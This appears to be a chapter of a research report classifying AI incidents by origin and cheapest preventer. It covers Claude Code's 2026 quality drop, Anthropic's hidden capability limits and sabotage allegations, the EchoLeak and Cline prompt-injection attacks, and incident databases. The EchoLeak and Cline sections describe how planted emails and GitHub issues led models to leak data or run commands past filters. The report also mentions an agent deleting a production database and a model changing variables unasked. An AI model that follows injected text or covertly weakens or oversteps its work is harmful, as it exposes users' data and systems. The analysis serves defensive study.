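On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after users said they preferred the higher intelligence.

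On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to save time and money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make strange tool choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits faster, because each trimmed request no longer matched the stored copy and so needed more processing.

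This bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

Anthropic made a third change on 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7. To make the model less wordy, it added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time, as xAI had done with Grok, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

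### How users explained the decline

By April, many users believed the decline was deliberate. Some called it "AI shrinkflation", according to VentureBeat, meaning the same price for a weaker product. Others thought Anthropic was throttling the model when demand was high. Anthropic denied this, but the suspicion had some basis. On 26 March, the day the caching bug went out, the company had announced that subscribers would use up their session limits faster at busy times. The bug and the announced change could both have made people run out sooner.

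Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic had disclosed the effort change in a dialog box and in its list of changes, but some users missed it. One programmer wrote on the forum Hacker News that they learned of the lower default only after the quality of Claude's work had collapsed, and that fixing things took perhaps a day.

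Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published the most detailed complaint on 2 April. She drew on 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and reported that since February Claude had been reasoning less and editing code before researching it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News. He said a recent change hid the model's reasoning from users without reducing it, so files saved on a user's computer could make it look as if the reasoning had disappeared.

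Cherny also named two changes that could have reduced the reasoning itself. "Adaptive thinking" had let the model decide how long to reason since 9 February, and the lower effort default followed in March. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a decline in February. InfoQ (2026) found that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely matched the postmortem, but all three causes in the postmortem date from March or later.

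Cherny, again posting as bcherny, reported on five transcripts from another dissatisfied user. The sessions had run at high effort, so the default effort setting wasn't the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, and the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning. If the model had learned to judge badly when a question needed thought, the fault would be flawed learned generalisation.

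The evidence for this is thin. One user found that switching adaptive thinking off made a huge difference, but the person who had sent the transcripts soon got similarly poor results with it off. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that "the models themselves were not to blame". That is true of the three causes Anthropic listed in its postmortem, but the postmortem never mentions adaptive thinking.

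### What could outsiders have established?

Outsiders could have shown that quality had fallen, but only with far more testing than most of them did. The company behind the BridgeBench benchmark announced on 12 April that Opus 4.6's accuracy had dropped from 83.3 to 68.3 percent. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, replied that the earlier run had 6 tasks and the later one 30. On the 6 tasks they shared, the score had fallen only from 87.6 to 85.4 percent.

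A small decline takes thousands of runs to detect. Suppose an agent solves 70 percent of a set of tasks and a change lowers this to 67 percent. A tester who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, needs about 3,750 independent runs of each version. Anthropic can do that many runs before a release, but few customers can.

Outsiders could have learned more about the cause by comparing routes to the same model. In 2025, neither output corruption nor the token selection bug affected Amazon's or Google's platforms, and the routing bug hit less than 0.0004 percent of requests on Google's. A commenter in an online discussion of *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), who used Claude Code through an employer, said that this figure matched their experience. If the same prompts had produced worse answers through Anthropic than through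 Google, that would have been good evidence against a change in the model. In 2026, the equivalent check was to run the same tasks through the API without Claude Code.

The 2026 causes were also easier for outsiders to investigate than the 2025 ones. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, and the faulty instruction to delete old reasoning was in the requests it sent. A determined programmer could in principle have intercepted those requests, as another Hacker News commenter suggested doing for a different purpose, and spotted the repeated deletions or the new line in the system prompt, then tested the effect of removing it. In 2025, users had no comparable way to find out which server had handled a request.

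### Deliberate limits can look the same

Users' suspicions of a deliberate change became more reasonable in June 2026. Around the time of each postmortem, Anthropic had written that it never intentionally degraded its models. It then released Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that weakened its answers on frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The company had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, but users would not be told when an answer had been weakened. After a day of criticism, it apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible.

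In November a former Anthropic contractor alleged that Claude sabotaged machine learning research "at every stage". According to Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, a spokesperson replied that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about such research while serving them, but had limited some AI research skills when training Fable 5.2. So this time Anthropic had deliberately changed what the model learned, although this doesn't show that the limits caused the failures people complained about.

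Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, had seen no full traces or repeatable experiments to support the allegation. In his own research, Claude had changed several variables between runs without telling him. Other companies' GPT and GLM models behaved similarly, which a hidden limit at Anthropic can't explain. He largely stopped Claude's unrequested changes by writing down a method that told it to change one thing at a time, which suggests that his original instructions had left too much open. Comparing models from different companies is easy, needs no server logs and would be a good first check when someone suspects sabotage.

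### Earlier detection and its privacy cost

Anthropic could have compared the platforms itself by sending each one a fixed set of prompts every day. This would have used some computing power but no customer data. It would probably have caught the output corruption quickly, since a simple script can look for Thai characters in English answers, and Anthropic added a test of this kind afterwards. The routing bug would have been harder to find. At a misrouting rate of 0.8 percent, about eight in a thousand prompts would have gone to the wrong servers, and their answers would have been only somewhat worse.

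Fixed prompts also can't cover every situation. Only a test that left a session idle for an hour and then resumed it could have triggered the caching bug. Even that test might have missed it, because a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

Reading customers' real conversations would have filled some of these gaps. Anthropic restricts engineers' access to them, especially when the user hasn't reported a problem, and it says this made the 2025 bugs harder to identify and reproduce. Lifting the restriction would expose a great deal of private code and correspondence to catch faults that affected a small share of requests. Reports that users choose to send expose much less, and Anthropic says they ultimately allowed it to identify and fix the 2026 problems. But they arrive only after someone has had a bad session, and users may not know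 what they are sharing. After Cherny read the five transcripts, one commenter asked whether he could see the text of a session from its ID alone.

A better code review might have been enough to prevent the caching bug. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change along with all the relevant code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 didn't. The company began tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the model's April release, so it may already have had Opus 4.7 when the bug went out.

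### Coding the two episodes

All three 2025 bugs and the caching bug were software faults, because the code didn't do what its developers intended. The 25-word limit fits flawed specification, because a careful clerk who could hardly write anything down between steps might also do worse work, though nobody had asked for that, and rewriting the instruction solved the problem. The effort default is a weaker example of flawed specification, because the model put in less effort as Anthropic had instructed, which suited people with simple tasks and hurt those with hard ones.

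| | Claude, August–September 2025 | Claude Code, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported origin | Software fault | Software fault (caching); flawed specification (prompt line, and less clearly the effort default); flawed learned generalisation possible |
| Missing safeguard | Continuous quality tests on live servers | Gradual release with broader quality tests |
| Main fix, and who made it | Routing corrected and two changes rolled back, by Anthropic | Caching code fixed and two decisions reversed, by Anthropic |
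| Other cheap fixes | Use of another platform (customers who knew of the problem) | Effort set back to high (users) |
| Party the rule names | Anthropic; also the compiler's developers for token selection | Anthropic |
| Cheapest preventer | Anthropic, probably the teams serving the models | Anthropic, probably the Claude Code team |
| Prediction | Hit for routing and output corruption; partial hit for token selection | Hit |

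Classifying the token selection fault by origin only partly identifies who could have prevented it, because two parties owned code that contributed to it. The compiler's developers could have repaired the approximate search, but Anthropic had known since December 2024 that top tokens sometimes disappeared on these chips. It could have kept its workaround or switched earlier to the exact search, which by September 2025 reduced efficiency only slightly.

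As with Grok, it was easy to identify the right company using the rule. Anthropic both trained and served the models, so even users who wrongly blamed the model were blaming the right company. Knowing the origin was more useful inside Anthropic, where it distinguished the people who trained Claude from those who could end the problem by correcting a route, restoring a setting or deleting a line.

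## EchoLeak and the Cline package: attacks whose cheapest remedies lay in different places

Unlike the bugs in Claude's servers, which nobody intended, EchoLeak and the Cline incident both began with prompt injection, text written to misdirect an AI system. In 2025, researchers demonstrated EchoLeak by showing that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, disclose a company's private data. In early 2026, an unknown person stole a credential from Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent, and someone then used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's software. Copilot's customers could do almost nothing about EchoLeak, but Cline could have stopped the attack on its software in minutes.

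### Why prompt injection works

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. When someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the harness sends the model the request and the page together. The model is trained to follow instructions, but nothing in the format limits it to those in the request. It has to infer from wording and position which text to follow and which to work on. An attacker who controls some of the data can therefore write something that resembles an instruction. Microsoft (2025) explains that a plain text file is enough to do this.

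Programmers can protect a database from a similar attack by checking that each input has the expected form. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that this isn't reliable for language models, because ordinary language has no fixed form to check.

Developers can at least mark the boundary more clearly. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique puts random markers around outside text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it, and developers use the system prompt to tell the model not to obey anything in that text. The model still has to interpret the markers and the warning, so Microsoft calls Spotlighting a probabilistic defence, one that makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. A deterministic defence, such as code that blocks a known way of sending data out, works whatever the model does, and is a safeguard in the terms used here.

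### EchoLeak: a leak that researchers demonstrated

Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their emails, files and chats and passing what it finds to a model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email its employees. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs, a security group, wrote an email whose instructions seemed to address its human reader. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email together with confidential material. Its answer would then cause the employee's browser to send some of that material to an outside server. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

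Microsoft had several defences. A trained classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the browser loaded images only from approved addresses. The researchers got past all of them. Ravia adds that such classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real injections are scarce.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. Kumar and colleagues therefore record EchoLeak as a demonstration rather than realised harm.

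### Cline: a report that nobody answered

Cline develops its software on GitHub, where users report problems by opening "issues". On 21 December 2025 the company set up an agent to deal with new issues. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code Action, Anthropic's program for running Claude in GitHub's automated jobs. Cline makes its own coding agent, but here it was the deployer of Anthropic's. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands on a temporary machine.

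The agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but its job shared a cache of reusable files with the nightly job that published new versions. An intruder who controlled the agent's job could therefore reach the nightly job, which held the publishing tokens.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private channel and by email. His account, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), lists three more attempts to reach the company, the last on 7 February. Nobody at Cline acted on them. Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

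The intruder didn't get the idea from Khan's article. For *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched an archive of GitHub activity and found that an unknown account had planted the hostile issue on 28 January, 12 days before the article appeared. The issue's wording followed tests that Khan had run on his own copy of the project, which he had left public. In a later note, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan stressed that he never tested on Cline's own project.

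Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens on 9 February. It deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers install Cline's command-line program. Staff saw no active tokens on npm's management page, but that page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February someone wrote anonymously to Khan that the stolen credentials still worked. He passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that all the old tokens were invalid.

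On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, the agent that began deleting Summer Yue's inbox six days later. Cline released a clean version and revoked the right token about eight hours after the unauthorised release.

Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, puts downloads at about 4,000. This is plausible, because a report in the AI Incident Database gives the program's normal traffic as around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. Build systems download packages too, so the number of people affected is unknown. Cline calls the addition benign and says nobody accessed user data. Likhith considers it dangerous because OpenClaw has broad access to a computer and can keep running in the background.

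### How compromise overlaps with the other origins

Both cases pass the test for adversarial compromise, since neither attack works without the planted text. But both attacks would also fail if the text stayed in place and the model treated it as data. The same is true of every successful prompt injection, because an injection succeeds only if the model follows text that it should have treated as data. Under the coding rule, flawed learned generalisation must therefore be listed as an origin every time.

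The careful clerk test gives the same result. Cline's instructions to the agent labelled the issue's title as a title, and a clerk sorting complaints wouldn't follow an instruction in a complaint's heading to install a program. Khan reports that Claude followed such an instruction in every test he ran.

The overlap doesn't extend to attacks that bypass the model. The people who installed version 2.3.0 got OpenClaw because npm ran a command in the package, as it would for any other package, so that stage involved no model error.

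EchoLeak probably involved a software fault as well. Microsoft's filter was meant to remove outside links, but it missed some forms of link. If it had caught them all, the data couldn't have left by this route. The public vulnerability record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, supports this reading because it shows that Microsoft filed the flaw under a general software weakness, the failure to neutralise special elements in output before another component uses it.

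There is less evidence of a software fault at Cline. The company had chosen to let anyone start the agent and to let the agent run commands, and GitHub's caches worked as GitHub had designed them. The broad tools and the shared cache lacked safeguards. Deleting the wrong token during the clean-up was a human mistake. If npm intended its page to list every token, the page had a bug, but npm may have designed it to show only some.

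### Why not name the attacker?

Whoever planted the issue helped cause the Cline incident and deserves blame for it, but naming this person wouldn't have protected Cline. Nobody has identified the account's owner, and the account no longer exists. Bargury thinks it belonged to someone who hunts for security flaws, partly because the package did so little damage. He also found three accounts trying related attacks on a test project at another company, New Relic, in late January. If this intruder had lost interest, another could have exploited the same weakness, and a security firm had already published the pattern of settings that made it possible.

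Calabresi's thought experiment about bribes also fails here, because a company that paid strangers not to attack would soon attract more would-be attackers. Companies can sensibly pay for reports of weaknesses instead. Khan had sent Cline such a report, and Cline ignored it.

Prosecution may deter some attackers, but system designers have to plan for the rest. EchoLeak involved no attacker to deter, because researchers found the flaw and reported it.

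### Who could have closed each route?

| Party | EchoLeak | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI: train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved emails | Anthropic: train the model to ignore instructions in issues |
| Agent maker | Microsoft: keep outside email apart from private data; block every route out | Anthropic: refuse to run commands for an agent that anyone can start |
| Deployer | Customers: limit the files Copilot can read | Cline: remove the agent's command access; answer the report; test the old token |
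| Infrastructure provider | Microsoft again, which ran the mail and file services | GitHub: separate caches for jobs with secrets; npm: list every active token |

Microsoft could do far more than its customers to prevent EchoLeak. Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral mention options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications, but only as something that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced. Windows Central's headline, *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, could therefore mislead readers into thinking that customers only had to change a default. Customers can use sensitivity labels to keep certain files away from Copilot, which would have limited what a leak could contain but not prevented it.

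Microsoft also had reason to expect an attack of this kind, because Willison (2025) had already seen the same sort of leak in a dozen products. He attributes it to a combination of private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out, so removing any one of these prevents it. The repair took Microsoft about four months, so it may not have been easy, but it protected every customer at once. Microsoft handled a later flaw the same way, and Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* again states that customers need to do nothing.

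Cline had more opportunities to prevent its incident than any other party, and they took less effort. It could have given the agent only the tools for reading files and answering issues, as Khan recommended. It could have stopped using the cache in its release jobs, which would have added a few minutes to each build. If it had acted on Khan's report within 26 days, the intruder would have found nothing to attack. Even after the theft, Cline could have tested the old token and found that it still worked. It now requires such a test whenever it replaces a credential.

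Anthropic could also have done more. By November 2025, Anthropic's *Security* (2025), part of the documentation for Claude Code Action, called opening the agent to everyone a "significant security risk". Yet according to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's own example of an agent for sorting issues was open to everyone. Nobody has shown that Cline copied the example. Anthropic also makes Claude Code users responsible for reviewing commands before approving them, which helps little when an agent runs unattended.

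A change to Claude Code Action dated 13 January 2026 would have made the program stop with an error unless a project explicitly acknowledged the risk of the open setting. Anthropic rated the problem as low severity in its description of the change. The change can't have been in force at Cline, because the settings Khan published contain no such acknowledgement and the attack succeeded two weeks after the change was dated. If it had been in force, someone at Cline would have had to look at the setting again before the attack.

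The argument for placing the remedy with Railway rather than PocketOS was that one change can protect many customers. It also favours Anthropic here, since Microsoft (2026) describes the same mix of outside text, powerful tools and secrets in agents from several vendors. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, found a flaw in Anthropic's program that exposed Anthropic's own projects, so expertise alone doesn't protect a deployer.

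But unlike PocketOS, which hadn't realised what its token could do, Cline had a written warning in the documentation and then a report about its own project. Anthropic also couldn't see that Cline's cache led to Cline's publishing tokens. So Cline could probably have prevented this incident with the least effort. For projects that never receive such a report, Anthropic may be better placed to prevent an attack.

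GitHub and npm could have protected many projects too. In November 2025, GitHub began clearing overfull caches immediately instead of once a day. According to Khan, that change made this kind of attack much easier. A monitoring service flagged version 2.3.0 14 minutes after its release, partly because it lacked the proof of origin that Cline's earlier releases carried. npm could in principle have held the release until Cline confirmed it, though such a rule would sometimes delay legitimate releases.

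### Would a better model remove the weakness?

None of these remedies makes the model harder to mislead. There is a good case that only better training removes the weakness at its source. Each safeguard blocks one route of attack, and Microsoft's experience shows how easily a safeguard can leave a gap. Safeguards also make agents less useful. If Copilot ignores outside email, it misses information that employees need, and an agent that can't run commands can't check whether a reported bug is real. A model that reliably distinguished instructions from data would avoid both problems for every deployer.

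Training has reduced the weakness without removing it. Sysdesign-wiki, a technical site, quotes figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Prompt injections had a success rate of 21.7 percent over 100 attempts against Opus 4.6, and 40.7 percent against the older Sonnet 4.5. Against the smaller Haiku 4.5, they reached 58.4 percent after only 10 attempts. These figures are second-hand, and because the models differ in size as well as training, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Anthropic has since released several newer models, which may do better.

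The number of attempts matters as much as the rate. Suppose 21.7 percent is the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds. Each attempt then has only about a 1 in 400 chance of success, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 91 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Opening an issue on GitHub is free, and the intruder at Cline opened several within a few days. Real attackers can also learn from their failures, so the true chance may be higher.

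Microsoft calls the risk of prompt injection inherent in how current models process language, and doesn't rely on blocking every injection. It also advises developers to assume injection is inevitable and design systems to contain it. Its researchers are working on information-flow control, an older security technique that tracks where data came from and restricts what a program may do with it. This could keep an agent more useful than removing its tools would.

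Better training is still worthwhile because it would lower the risk from attack routes that nobody has thought to close, much as retraining was worth adding to the delayed deletion in the invented shops. But at the time, OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't have made training as reliable as blocking a link or removing a tool.

### Coding the two cases

In both cases, the party that controlled the point of entry also decided that outsiders' text would reach the agent. Microsoft made that decision for email in Copilot, and Cline made it for issues.

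| | EchoLeak, June 2025 (no documented harm) | Cline, January–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported origin | Adversarial compromise and flawed learned generalisation; software fault (probable) | Adversarial compromise and flawed learned generalisation |
| Missing safeguard | Separation of outside email from private data | Restricted tools for the agent; separate cache for release jobs |
| Main fix, and who made it | Repairs on its own servers, by Microsoft | Removal of the agent and replacement of tokens, by Cline |
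| Other cheap fixes | Limits on the files Copilot can read (customers), which reduce a leak without preventing it | Refusal of the open setting without an acknowledgement (Anthropic); a complete token list (npm) |
| Party the rule names | Microsoft, for the entry point and the filter; OpenAI, for the model | Cline, for the entry point; Anthropic, for the model |
| Cheapest preventer | Microsoft | Cline (probable) |
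| Prediction | Partial hit | Partial hit |

A study that allowed one label per case would probably record only the compromise, and the rule would then score a full hit in both cases. If Anthropic was the party that could have prevented the Cline attack most easily, the result would still be a partial hit, but for the wrong reason. The rule selects Anthropic because it trained Claude, whereas the easy remedy available to Anthropic was a check in Claude Code Action.

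## What public incident databases record about causes and safeguards

Classifying the Cline incident required a researcher's disclosure, the company's postmortem and an archive of GitHub activity. Few incidents leave that much evidence, and those few can't show how often knowing a failure's origin is enough to identify who could have prevented the harm. Public incident databases hold thousands of shorter records. If those records included causes and safeguards, researchers could classify hundreds of cases the same way.

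### How an incident becomes a record

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database (AIID) a news article or another public document, and its editors decide whether it describes a new incident. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This counterfactual test is much coarser than repairing a single suspected cause. It removes the whole system, so it can show that AI was involved without showing what was wrong with it.

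Editors then write a title and a description of about 500 characters. They also fill in four fields: who developed the system, who deployed it, who suffered or nearly suffered the harm, and which systems played a part. None of these fields records the cause or safeguards, and none lists infrastructure providers as responsible parties. Railway, which could have prevented the PocketOS incident most easily, would therefore normally appear only among the systems. Atherton and McGregor suggest viewing incidents as misuse, failure or security problems, but they offer these categories as overlapping aids to analysis. They also warn researchers that an incident's title does not establish its technical cause.

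Two of AIID's exclusion rules affect any study of prevention. Editors normally exclude attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, and poor service that had no serious consequences. This would usually exclude EchoLeak and the drops in Claude's quality, although the prediction rule was most clearly correct about the Claude bugs. Editors also usually exclude events in which a built-in safeguard worked. In the guide's example, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near miss, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down does not. This is reasonable for a database of harm, but it means AIID can't show how often safeguards succeed.

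AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) accepts a wider range of events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) quotes its definition of an incident, which includes sudden public events that only potentially cause harm. AIAAIC's editors work by hand from public sources and mainly code the type of risk and harm, the sector, the system and governance questions. In June 2026 AIAAIC held 2,249 records and AIID held 1,505.

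The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) covers only agents and related systems. Kumar and colleagues compiled it to record how each failure happened. They searched 17 kinds of source, including the general databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They required each record to have a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation from it, and set aside another 52 leads without this support. They acknowledge that a quotation proves only that the source made a claim, not that every detail of the claim is true.

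### Two schemes for labelling causes

AIID hosts several optional schemes for classifying its incidents, though Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database.

Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) comes closest to recording an origin. An annotator labels the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical failure behind the harm. News reports rarely describe the technology, so the annotator marks each label "known" if it almost certainly applies or "potential" if it probably does, and attaches the passage that supports it. Even a "known" cause is a confident judgment based on reading, because nobody has to test it by repairing the suspected flaw and rerunning the system.

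On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known cause is generalisation failure, listed for 68 incidents and as a potential cause for another 24. This sounds like flawed learned generalisation, but few of the systems resemble today's agents. Their most common known purposes are autonomous driving (37 incidents), face recognition (24) and chatbots (18). The second most common known cause, "unsafe exposure or access" (47 incidents), sounds more like a missing safeguard. If so, GMF counts some missing safeguards as causes, whereas the coding used here does not.

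The labels can also be too broad to identify a repair. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, a failure GMF attributes to "distributional bias". They point out that fuller records might show whether human raters' instructions had biased the training feedback. If so, the specification would have been flawed, and the people who wrote the instructions could have fixed it. Ezell and colleagues also repeat an example from *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) about two crashes involving the same type of self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misidentified stop sign. A classifier could easily give both crashes the same technical cause.

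The scheme from MIT's AI Risk Repository asks three simpler questions. "Entity" is whether a human or an AI was the main cause, "intent" is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and "timing" is whether the problem arose before or after deployment. Software assigns the labels automatically, which makes it practical to cover many incidents. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows these results for 988 of them:

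| Question | Most common answer | Next | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI: 699 | Human: 281 | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 | Intentional: 416 | 12 |
| Timing | After deployment: 958 | Before deployment: 22 | 8 |

None of the three answers corresponds to an origin. "Entity" is defined as whichever cause a source presents as the main one, so the Kiro outage could be labeled "AI" based on the Financial Times's account and "human" based on Amazon's. "Intentional" includes a fraudster who makes a deepfake with a working tool, which isn't adversarial compromise because nobody turned the tool against its owner. "Timing" puts 97 percent of incidents in the same group. A flaw introduced in training would usually fall in that group too, because the harm happens once people use the model.

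MIT's tracker also has a page where a language model lists possible causes for each incident (MIT AI Risk Repository). The list could suggest what to investigate, but the model uses public reports and can't recover facts they omit. The MIT AI Risk Repository advises treating patterns in the classified data as indicative and checking them by other means.

### Most records don't describe the safeguards

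AIR separately records how an incident became public, whether the agent or a person acted, and whether anyone suffered real consequences. The other databases often combine these questions.

| How the incident became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, or attempted attack, in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to those responsible | 199 | 2 |
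| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Only some of the 92 failures without an adversary could be further cases like Replit and PocketOS, because nearly half involve physical machines that don't use generative AI. In the detailed breakdown by Kumar and colleagues, a generative system took the harmful action in 38 of the 92, and 34 of those caused real harm. That would still be several times as many cases as the preceding sections cover, if the records described them fully.

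According to its website, the Agent Incident Registry (2026) codes "whether a safeguard existed and held" for every incident. In the paper, Kumar and colleagues report that the sources don't state how controls performed in 390 of the 487 records (80 percent). The tools an agent had access to are unknown in all 487. The sources also contain too little information about what authority the agent had and whether anyone could reverse the damage. The website's claim is compatible with the paper only because "unknown" is an allowed code. Using that code is better than assuming that an agent had no safeguards whenever a source doesn't mention them. Kumar and colleagues leave these fields out of their statistical analysis.

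Because of this gap, we can't test the prediction rule on most of these records. Suppose all we knew about PocketOS was that a coding agent had deleted a production database and its backups without being told to. We could tentatively classify this as flawed learned generalisation, and under the rule we would predict that the model developer could have prevented it. To check this, we would have to compare what each party could have done to prevent the deletion, so we would need to know what the token could do, which deletions Railway delayed and what guardrails Cursor offered. Without these facts, the answer could plausibly be Anthropic, Cursor, PocketOS or Railway.

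Missing information about safeguards can also make a failure's origin unclear. If a record doesn't mention a confirmation step, we can't tell whether nobody built one or a bug disabled it, and only the bug would count as a software fault.

The remaining records could establish little about how often the rule is right. Suppose the 97 records that say how controls performed also contained everything else we needed, and the rule was right in 58 of them, or about 60 percent. Its success rate across the registry could then be anywhere from 12 percent, if it were wrong in all the other 390 records, to 92 percent, if it were right in all of them. The 97 are probably not typical, so they give us little basis for narrowing this range. A security researcher who gets past a filter will naturally describe it, while a reporter covering a deletion may never ask whether there was one. Kumar and colleagues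 add that people seldom report controls that worked.

The registry's compilers disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, and that this conflict of interest bears on which incidents they collected and how they coded them. They planned a way to correct records independently of the employer, but it wasn't running when they froze the data for the paper. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so there is no measure of independent agreement. A security company could benefit from making attacks look common. I don't think the registry's many vulnerability reports are evidence of such a bias, because security researchers publish a great deal and the compilers warn against using their counts as failure rates. But the conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to check the doubtful classifications.

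### Few incidents come with an explanation

For most of the cases coded so far, the evidence about causes came from the companies involved, which is unusual. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers all 962 incidents in AIID in March 2025 and 4,743 reports about them. Only 48 incidents (5 percent) had a report that editors had tagged as a response, meaning a public acknowledgement by a party allegedly responsible for the system.

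The number with a useful explanation is probably even smaller, because a response can be tagged for directly acknowledging the incident without saying what happened, why it happened or what will change. Among incidents added since AIID began tagging responses in 2023, the share was still only 5.8 percent, so the late start doesn't fully explain the low figure. The editors may also have missed some companies' statements.

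Richards and colleagues agree with an earlier criticism that press reports usually contain too little technical detail for developers to learn how to avoid the same failure. They also write that experts had not yet added speculative labels for the technical causes of any incident, which is hard to reconcile with the GMF labels. They therefore use AIID to study how people and institutions respond to harm. Knowing who was responsible didn't reliably lead to a response. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses even though a large technology company had both developed and deployed the system.

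This limits what we can infer from Replit, Railway, xAI, Anthropic and Cline, all of which publicly explained or at least acknowledged their incidents. Companies may be more willing to explain a failure that they have already fixed easily. If so, the well-documented cases will tend to be those where the company that explained the failure also had an easy fix.

Official investigations can fill the gap. Richards and colleagues describe Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae was able to identify 24 sources of risk, some technical and some organisational, because public bodies had investigated the crash and published the details. Most incidents in AIID have had no such investigation.

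### Each collection favours different causes

The failure origins recorded in a collection depend heavily on how cases get into it. Three more collections show this, because their compilers were looking for very different things.

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University assembled the largest of these collections from AIAAIC and AIID. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for incidents tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates, and they kept 695 in which an agent had failed in its interaction with people. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include companion chatbots and voice assistants, and in 65 percent of the incidents a person was involved each time the system contributed.

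They also checked how many incidents they might have missed. Among 20 AIAAIC records and 16 AIID records with "agent" in the title, only six incidents appeared in both. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same formula gives 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 incidents, of which the two databases contained 30. The formula assumes that each database records incidents independently. Since both rely heavily on the press, an incident in one is more likely to be in the other, so the true number is probably higher than 53.

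In the second check, Wang and colleagues read 280 of the 2,775 records that the search hadn't picked out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of those in the two databases that met the criteria. None of the 23 required a new category, so the list of failure types seems fairly complete despite the missed incidents.

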